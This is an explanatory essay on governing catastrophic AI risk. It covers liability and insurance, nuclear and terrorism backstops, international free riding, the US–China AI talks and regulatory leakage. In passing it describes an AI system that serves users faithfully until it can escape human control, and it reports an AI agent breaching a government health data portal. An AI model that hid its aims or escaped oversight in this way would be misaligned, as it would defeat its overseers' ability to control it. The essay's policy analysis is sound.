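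Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because people take less care when someone else will pay (moral hazard). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's pressure on its clients more than offsets this effect. He expects the largest benefit from insuring rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders. A company whose model harms strangers may not lose customers the way a company that sells dangerous tools does. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

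*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a success in medicine. Researchers on the Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice claims and turned them into advice on good practice, which helped to cut deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get.

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it did little to make policyholders safer. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers knew little about how often attacks happened, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Insurers assessed customers' defences by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. An insurer that asked harder questions risked losing customers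 to one that did not. After a breach, some of the lawyers whom insurers supplied discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, fearing that the record would help opponents in court.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive, and credits nervous cyber insurers with making it standard to use multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity besides the password). The two accounts are compatible, since Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require such controls but doubt that a questionnaire can show whether a company has set them up properly.

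AI catastrophe looks more like cyber risk than malpractice, since insurers lack a large set of similar cases to compare and experts do not agree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore think California was right to begin with compulsory reporting. But there are very few frontier developers, so a specialised insurer could inspect five companies far more closely than a cyber insurer can inspect thousands.

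### Is an AI catastrophe insurable?

Insurers judge new risks by a list of conditions that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses the list to six. Losses should be accidental, independent of one another and limited in size. Insurers should be able to estimate their probability and severity, and both sides should find the premium acceptable. Customers should not cause losses deliberately or grow careless once they have cover.

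The odds of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated from past catastrophes because none has happened, but that does not rule out insurance. Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and says they can charge extra for uncertainty. Forward-looking tests of a model could partly replace data on past claims. But any premium would depend on the same disputed probabilities as estimates of what prevention is worth.

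Independence matters because an insurer relies on claims in one place being offset by a lack of claims elsewhere. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a total loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. The chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500. Suppose instead that all the businesses use the same AI model, which has a 1% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion.

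The real market is closer to the second case than insurers would like. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new problem in insuring AI. They regard the other problems as familiar ones or ones that better engineering should address.

An AI catastrophe could cause losses larger than insurers can pay. The think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, and that specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The threshold for a catastrophic property loss under California's law is $1 billion, more than three times OpenAI's reported cover.

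Moral hazard is a problem because insurers can rarely see which models a customer runs or how carefully it controls them. Moral hazard is also why insurers will not cover deliberate harm. A terrorist cannot insure against the consequences of his attack, but the developer whose model helped him could in principle insure against being found negligent.

### The exclusions of 2026

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that remove cover for generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes model policy language for much of the industry, published three of them. The table follows the descriptions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

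| ISO form | Harm from generative AI that the policy no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from the customer's products or completed work |

According to a CSIS paper, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, mostly these three, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification organizations, sponsored the paper.) Insurers with approval may not use the exclusions. AIG obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it, and in July 2026 an executive who had helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Some may hold back for fear of losing customers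 to rivals that still cover AI.

The clauses do not distinguish between small and large losses, and the lawsuits that prompted them are mostly ordinary. A third of the AI cases in a study cited by Insurance Journal involved patents, copyright or personal injuries such as breaches of privacy. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further than ISO with an exclusion for certain other policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The exclusions therefore show that insurers find AI claims hard to price, but they are little evidence of how likely insurers think a catastrophe is.

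Some insurers, by contrast, are selling policies that cover AI explicitly. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that older policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning them, and that cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their forecast is reasonable for chatbots that give bad advice but less reassuring for catastrophes, since a $1 trillion loss would be about 60 times the size of the American cyber insurance market.

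### Firms that cannot pay

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it owed. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. A precaution that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk saves society $500 million a year in expected losses but saves the developer only $50 million.

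The developer would willingly pay for this precaution only if it stood to lose at least $600 billion. Very valuable companies therefore have better incentives than small ones, even though much of their value consists of hoped-for profits that would vanish in a disaster. The prospect of losing that value deters the owners equally whether it would go to the victims or disappear.

Contracts reduce the incentive further. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what the company owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS. A hospital that paid $1 million a year and lost $100 million could recover at most $1 million. People who never signed the contract can still sue for more.

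Compulsory insurance works best when the possible loss exceeds what the developer is worth but not what insurers can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $5 billion accident, and could halve that chance for $10 million a year. The precaution cuts society's expected losses by $25 million a year but the developer's own by only $5 million, so the developer doesn't take it. Nor will it buy full insurance voluntarily, because the premium would be at least $50 million a year for a risk that costs its owners an average of $10 million. If the law requires the full $5 billion of cover, the precaution can reduce the premium by up to $25 million a year, which gives the developer a reason to take it.

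Some evidence from outside AI supports this. Trout cites research on environmental damage, which found that companies unable to pay for their accidents took less care, and a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower, which found that compulsory insurance improved results in drilling.

The same policy would do almost nothing about the trillion-dollar loss. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. But an insurer with $5 billion at stake saves, on average, only $2.5 million a year when the yearly risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, so it cannot offer a discount large enough to justify a $300 million precaution. The insurer is also judgment-proof, because it cannot pay claims that exceed its own capital.

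The type of insurer also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive puts no outside money at risk, so it adds no outside pressure. Trout would ban pure captives and require the major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own jointly. Cyber insurers relaxed their inspections to keep customers, but an insurer without competitors would not have to.

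### Layers of cover for nuclear accidents and terrorism

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers made clear they would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price the utilities could pay. Today each reactor's operator buys private insurance, which pays first. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors contribute to a second layer. The government is the last resort, but the act caps the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide on further compensation.

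Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 reactors, each with $500 million of private insurance, and that an accident at any one of them can oblige operators to pay up to $100 million per reactor. That reactor's insurance and the operators' payments would together cover up to $10.5 billion. After an $8 billion accident, the private insurer would pay $500 million and the operators would pay $75 million per reactor.

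According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues outline an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, each would owe up to $4 billion, enough to give them a stake in one another's precautions. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes a similar form of shared liability, modelled on the associations that pay claims when an American insurer fails. A $20 billion fund would still cover only 2% of a trillion-dollar loss.

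A reactor accident is also easier to recognise than an AI one. Reactors stand in known places under a single regulator. Thousands of companies use the same AI model in their own software, so a failure might show up as many separate claims. When the stakes are high, insurers and policyholders fight over what counts as a covered event. The drug company Merck spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. CSIS recommends that Congress define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies it.

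After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government shares the largest losses with insurers once the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism. The act caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, and Weil says Congress could change the cap to suit another danger. The act can apply to terrorist cyberattacks, but an AI system that escaped by accident would presumably not qualify.

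A government backstop makes victims more likely to be compensated, but it can weaken prevention. If taxpayers promise to pay everything above $20 billion and charge nothing for the promise, neither developers nor insurers gain from avoiding the part of the loss above that level. CSIS notes evidence that terrorism insurance has had this effect, and prefers the nuclear model because the industry pays first. It would also have Congress wait for better data on losses before committing any public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that the worst AI harms could exceed the capacity of any single state, which would limit what a backstop could cover.

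### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond what compensates the victim. This sum would reflect the part of the possible catastrophe's harm for which nobody could ever collect compensation.

In the trillion-dollar example, the developer could pay at most $100 billion, which leaves $900 billion beyond the reach of any court. At odds of 1 in 1,000, that part has an expected cost of $900 million a year. Suppose the same careless practices also cause a near miss once every ten years on average. To make the developer bear the missing cost, the court must add $9 billion in each case. In symbols, the punitive damages are

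D = p × (L − F) / q

where p is the yearly chance of catastrophe, L is the loss, F is what the developer can pay and q is the yearly chance of a near miss. If the $300 million precaution halves both chances, it now saves the developer $450 million a year in expected punitive damages, plus the original $50 million. Its total saving equals society's, and it will take the precaution.

The scheme depends on near misses being fairly common. If they happen once in 1,000 years, the formula gives damages of $900 billion, which the developer cannot pay. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter catastrophes that give few warnings. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an article in Noema, describes one way such a catastrophe could happen, in which a system that understands its situation serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control.

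A developer might also spend only on preventing the near misses. In the example, a measure that halved them but left the catastrophe just as likely would still save the developer $450 million a year. Weil would therefore award the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would then have to decide which precautions would prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened, as well as how likely the disaster was.

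Courts could not easily adopt the idea on their own. American law generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges in his summary that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. SB 53 falls far short of this, since its maximum penalty is $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

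### When nobody is left to pay

After human extinction, no one could sue and no insurer would have to pay a claim. An insurer seeking only profit would therefore charge nothing for that risk, however likely it was. It also has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that bankrupts it from one ten times worse. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect such extreme risks. He would keep these risks under public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold insurers liable for false ones.

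His main answer is that precautions against losses that insurers can pay for should also make the worst disasters less likely. These precautions include better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents. This is plausible for a model that escapes its developer's control, because smaller escapes could produce claims. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because claims over privacy, copyright or faulty advice give an insurer no reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone design a pathogen.

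Liability also does little to stop companies from free riding on one another's safety research. A post by the Institute for Law & AI points out that making developers pay for harm does not by itself solve such public-good problems.

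## Why do countries leave prevention to one another?

Governments can free ride on each other's precautions just as companies can. If one country pays for research that makes AI models easier to control, people everywhere are safer, but there is no world government to make other countries share the cost.

### What a self-interested country will pay for

Like a firm in Olson's theory, a government that cares only about its own people will pay for a precaution by itself only if its country's share of the benefit exceeds the full cost. If the country would bear a quarter of the world's losses, the global benefit must be more than four times the cost, and if it would bear a twentieth, more than twenty times.

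The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, China about a sixth and Britain about a thirtieth, so each would bear roughly that share of a global economic loss. The American share of the lives lost would be only about 4%.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and prevents $3 billion of expected losses worldwide. The United States gains $750 million and China gains $500 million, so neither will pay for it alone. Together they gain $1.25 billion, so if the United States paid $600 million and China $400 million, both would come out ahead. If their shares of the worldwide benefit stayed the same, they could jointly fund any precaution whose worldwide benefit was at least 2.4 times its cost. Alone, the United States would need a benefit of at least four times the cost, and China six times.

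This arithmetic explains less of the American record than one might expect. Free riding between countries can explain why a government does no more than its national interest requires, but not why it does less. Shulman and Thornley's package and a larger budget for CAISI could both be worthwhile even counting only American lives.

Britain's record also fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that small countries will leave the expense to large ones. Even if the new money for Britain's AI Security Institute had to last five years, Britain would be spending about three times as much each year as the United States spends on CAISI. Perhaps Britain gets benefits in return that other countries do not share, such as influence over developers and early access to their models.

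### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

How much countries free ride also depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that a public good's supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other cases.

In the weakest-link case, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each landowner builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. Water coming over the lowest wall floods the whole island, so a landowner gains nothing by building higher than his lowest neighbour, and building lower would reduce his own protection. The islanders can still end up with low walls if each expects the others to build low ones.

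In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts. If several missile-defense batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves everyone, so each battery's owner is tempted to let someone else buy the better interceptors.

Free riding should therefore be mildest in the weakest-link case and worst in the best-shot case. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction with players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

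The economist Scott Barrett applied the same distinctions to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, and a country as rich as the United States would have reason to do it alone. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, and eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link. Even a severe free-rider problem can therefore be easy to solve if one country gains enough from prevention to act for everyone.

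### Where AI measures belong

Some safety research is a best shot. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its developers, nobody else has to discover it. The United States could fund such work without waiting for China. Routine testing is closer to total effort, since each additional test may find a fault that earlier ones missed. But neither helps much if the developer of the most dangerous model ignores the results.

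Containment is closest to the weakest link, because a model that escapes from the least careful developer can do damage anywhere. The match is not exact, because more careful developers also add to the risk. Suppose three countries host equally dangerous models, and the yearly chance of an escape is 0.1% in two of them and 1% in the third. The total is about 1.2%. If one of the careful countries halves its risk, the total falls to 1.15%, but if the third country halves its risk, the total falls to 0.7%. The careful countries might therefore do better to pay for the third country's security than to improve their own, although a military rival is unlikely to give them access to its models.

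Defences against misuse fall into different categories. Safeguards that stop models from helping to design pathogens are a weakest-link problem, because a terrorist will look for the model that refuses least among those capable enough to help. Vaccine design is a best-shot problem. Disease surveillance depends on total effort, though an outbreak in a country with no surveillance can spread before anyone notices. Protecting a power grid from cyberattack mainly benefits the country that owns the grid, so countries have little opportunity to free-ride on one another.

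### When nobody knows where disaster begins

Countries might cooperate more readily if they knew exactly how much effort would prevent a catastrophe. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know the threshold and avoiding it is well worth the cost, the danger of crossing it is enough to enforce their agreement. A country that did less than it promised would bring the catastrophe on everyone, including itself.

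Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea on 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

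Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150. The others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel picked the value after they had bought their chips. For half of the groups in each set, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20.

| Threshold | Loss | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
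|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Known | Uncertain | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain | Known | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups with an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than groups that knew it, but bought about half as many chips. Sixteen of the 20 bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, and all four suffered the loss when the wheel was spun. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one member bought far fewer chips than pledged.

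The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the nine other members buy 15 chips each, the tenth member can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the probability of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group, but the buyer gets back only €0.20. Each member would finish with €30 if everyone bought all 20 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any.

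By the same arithmetic, a selfish player gains from buying an expensive chip once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether this range matters in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups cooperated when the uncertainty was small and failed to when it was large, and their behavior changed sharply around the predicted dividing line.

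AI is on the wrong side of that line, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before its developer could lose control of it, or how much precaution would be enough. The computing threshold in the state laws does not mark the point where danger begins. The students knew the odds, and other experiments have found that cooperation is even harder when players do not. Still, people seem to contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

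If governments behave like the students, research that narrows down where the danger begins would help negotiators more than better estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be. But the students played once, for small sums, in groups of ten equals, whereas governments negotiate for years and can inspect each other and retaliate. The most important AI negotiation also has only two parties.

### How every country got rid of smallpox

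Smallpox eradication shows that countries can succeed even when a single holdout could ruin the effort. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal in 1959 after a Soviet proposal, but the programme had little money until 1967, when the disease was still endemic in about 30 countries and killed roughly two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

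As long as smallpox was circulating anywhere, travellers could carry it back to countries that had eliminated it, so those countries had to keep paying for vaccination and border checks. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988), the WHO's official history, the United States spent about $150 million on such measures in 1968, nearly two decades after its last outbreak. The global programme from 1967 cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid roughly a third. The United States alone could have recovered the full cost in about two years by no longer needing these measures.

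Even so, the programme nearly failed to start. In 1966, WHO members approved its special budget by only two votes, which shows that a measure can be hard to fund even when it clearly passes the self-interest test.

Cold War rivalry did not prevent cooperation against smallpox. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's eradication programme. The goal of zero cases was as definite as the 150 chips. Infected people had an obvious rash, the virus had no animal host, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave years of protection. The WHO could therefore find the remaining outbreaks and check that each had ended.

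Containing dangerous AI models lacks most of these advantages. No country profited from smallpox, whereas a powerful model brings its owner money and perhaps military strength. Eradication also let countries stop vaccinating, but models would need guarding for as long as anyone had them. Laboratory stocks of the virus may be a closer comparison. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Governments then gave up or destroyed their stocks until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

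### Does AI fit the model?

The United States and China host most of the companies that train the most capable AI models, whereas the standard explanation assumes many countries, each too small to make much difference. Two countries can bargain, watch each other and respond to broken promises far more easily than 190 can.

Each country also has reason to fear its own accidents. If 80% of the damage from an escaped model fell on the country that built it, that country would gain from any containment measure whose benefit to the world was more than 1.25 times its cost. A share that large is plausible for an attack on a developer's own suppliers and customers, but less so for a pathogen or for software that spreads across the internet. Harm has already crossed a border. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a 2026 incident in which, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached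 an Australian government health data portal.

Rivalry creates a different problem from free riding. Suppose a precaution costs an American developer $1 billion and also delays it enough that $5 billion of business goes to a Chinese rival. The United States loses $6 billion, but the world loses only $1 billion, because the rival gains the other $5 billion. If the United States bears a quarter of the world's risk, it would refuse the precaution unless the benefit to the world were at least $24 billion, or 24 times the world's cost. If China imposed the same delay on its own developers, the American developer might keep the $5 billion of business. If so, the required benefit would fall to $4 billion. Governments also worry that strict rules would make developers move abroad.

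Most countries host no frontier developer and can do little about containment, however much they would suffer from a failure. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published before the recent laws, argued that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. The article proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It acknowledged that AI is much harder to define than nuclear material, and that countries negotiated the IAEA's creation while people were still living with the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

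China has its own reasons to want some rules. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* suggests that Beijing fears American firms will develop powerful cyberattack tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. But the contributor also thinks Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and expects it to pursue guardrails and faster deployment at the same time.

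### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After they met in Beijing in May, The Next Web reported that the two governments had not publicly agreed what their proposed "guardrails" would cover. Officials held a first session on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

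Later that month, the leaders agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

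An incident channel between the United States and China costs little and could benefit both countries directly. If an American AI agent escaped and disabled a Chinese hospital, a prompt warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. One would expect self-interested rivals to make this kind of agreement. But the channel does not oblige either country to make such an escape less likely.

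It also needs institutions that are not yet in place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own developers to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing on a warning. The United States has no general federal requirement to report such incidents, only the state laws. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to send a warning that revealed a weakness in its defences or what its models could do.

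Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new commitment would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The commitment also concerns weapons, so it would not stop a civilian developer from losing control of a model.

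The rivalry continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Bessent maintained that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He was treating safety as a best shot, in which the strongest country protects itself by staying ahead. A lead may help against a Chinese cyberattack, but it gives no protection if an American model escapes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at an event reported by VOA that the relationship might not support much more than the modest results of the September summit, partly because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

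Wider efforts have focused on sharing knowledge. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to work on common testing methods, and the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Binding rules seem much further off. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed regulating it globally, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

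## Would strict rules at home move the risk abroad?

Without binding global rules, a country that wants protection has to legislate alone. Opponents say this would only drive dangerous work to places with weaker rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that rejects this objection, reports that OpenAI has warned of such "regulatory arbitrage". After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

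Strict rules at home may move some of the risk abroad and so do less good than they appear to. They may even leave the world in more danger than if the country had done nothing, if enough of the risk moves or if it moves to sufficiently careless developers.

### A formula for leakage

Regulatory leakage is the movement of a regulated activity, and its risk, to places with weaker rules. The leakage rate L is the rise in risky activity abroad divided by the cut at home. Let r be the danger of a unit of foreign activity relative to a unit of domestic activity. The share of the targeted risk that a rule removes is then

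1 − rL

Suppose a rule prevents ten dangerous training runs at home and three more take place abroad as a result, so L is 0.3. If each foreign run is twice as dangerous as a domestic one, r is 2, and the three extra runs are as dangerous as six at home. The rule then reduces total danger by the equivalent of four domestic runs, or 40% of the danger from the ten it prevented. It would increase total danger if rL exceeded 1, which here would take more than five extra runs abroad.

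| Leakage rate L | Risk removed if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 | If r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 70% | 40% | −20% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 40% | −20% | −140% |

The value of r depends on how capable foreign models are and how carefully their developers handle them. If a foreign model could do half as much damage but its developer were four times as likely to lose control of it, r would be 0.5 × 4 = 2.

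The formula covers only activity that a rule stops, but most catastrophe-specific rules let developers continue if they take precautions. Suppose a rule pushes 5% of domestic activity abroad, where it is twice as dangerous, and cuts the risk from the other 95% by a fifth. The precautions remove 19% of the original domestic risk and the move abroad adds a net 5%, so total risk falls by 14%. The rule would raise total risk only if it pushed more than a sixth of the activity abroad.

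### How the risk could move

A developer could move its laboratory, or only its training runs, to another country. If it stayed, it could lose customers to foreign rivals, who would then have more money to build stronger models. Customers could also switch to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them and remove their safeguards.

Finally, foreign developers could catch up while the leaders wait, though this is not always leakage. If American companies pause for a month and Chinese companies continue as before, the American lead shrinks, but the Chinese models are no more dangerous than they would have been. The danger grows only if the narrower gap makes someone hurry, or if the Chinese companies gain money or staff from the pause.

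A pause could even slow the followers, because developers who train on the leaders' models would have less to copy if the leaders released less. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

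Governments might also weaken their own rules to attract investment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the likelihood of such a race to the bottom as an open research question.

### What happened with carbon and lead

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy. Emissions trading makes companies hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which gives them a reason to produce elsewhere. A tonne does the same harm wherever it enters the air, so r is 1.

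*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies. In the 25 modelling studies with comparable estimates, predicted leakage averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. Leakage is negative when emissions abroad also fall, for instance because cleaner technology spreads. At the average rate, a scheme would keep almost three-quarters of its benefit.

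Studies of what companies actually did mostly found less leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled the results and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) found no significant evidence that multinationals had shifted emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits for much of that time.

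Pooled estimates from four studies show that companies did invest more outside the regulated areas, especially in industries that need little heavy equipment. Most German companies in the European emissions trading scheme did not increase their foreign investment because of it, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*. Chinese pilot schemes, however, drove investment away even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne on average.

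Electricity may be a better guide to AI than steel or cement, because it crosses a border instantly and at little cost, and an AI service can reach a customer on another continent just as easily. Leakage from California's scheme was 45% in one model, mostly through power from neighbouring states. After north-eastern states began charging power stations for their emissions, stations outside the region burned more gas and, by most accounts, a little more coal.

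Rules on ordinary pollution have also moved production. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that amendments to the Clean Air Act led the American multinationals they covered to raise their foreign output by 9%. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that after the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply and Mexican recycling plants increased production. The health of babies born within two miles of those plants worsened relative to that of babies born slightly farther away. Mexico's rules were weaker, so r was probably above 1.

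### Have AI companies moved?

Nobody has measured L for AI. Frontier AI development seems harder to move than battery recycling because it depends on large data centers and scarce staff. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in a dataset of 500 supercomputers, and China had 15%. Staff are less concentrated, with 42% of leading AI researchers in the United States and 28% in China in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024). Relocating an American laboratory would therefore be expensive, but Chinese laboratories could expand without anyone relocating.

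Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might withdraw from the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. No frontier developer appears to have left because of the milder SB 53. Moving its head office to Texas would probably not free a company from California's rules if it still sold to Californians.

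Withholding products is more common. In 2023 Google released its Bard chatbot in Europe about two months later than in most of the world, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its next models that could process images out of the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both disputes mainly concerned personal data, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to rules aimed at catastrophes. Withholding a product also does not by itself move risk abroad, because the model is as dangerous to people elsewhere as it was before.

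This concern matters most for a small market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much. But the paper predicts that most of the economic gains will come from using AI rather than developing it. A country that lost some developers might therefore lose little income, as long as it could still buy their products.

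### How far behind are foreign and open models?

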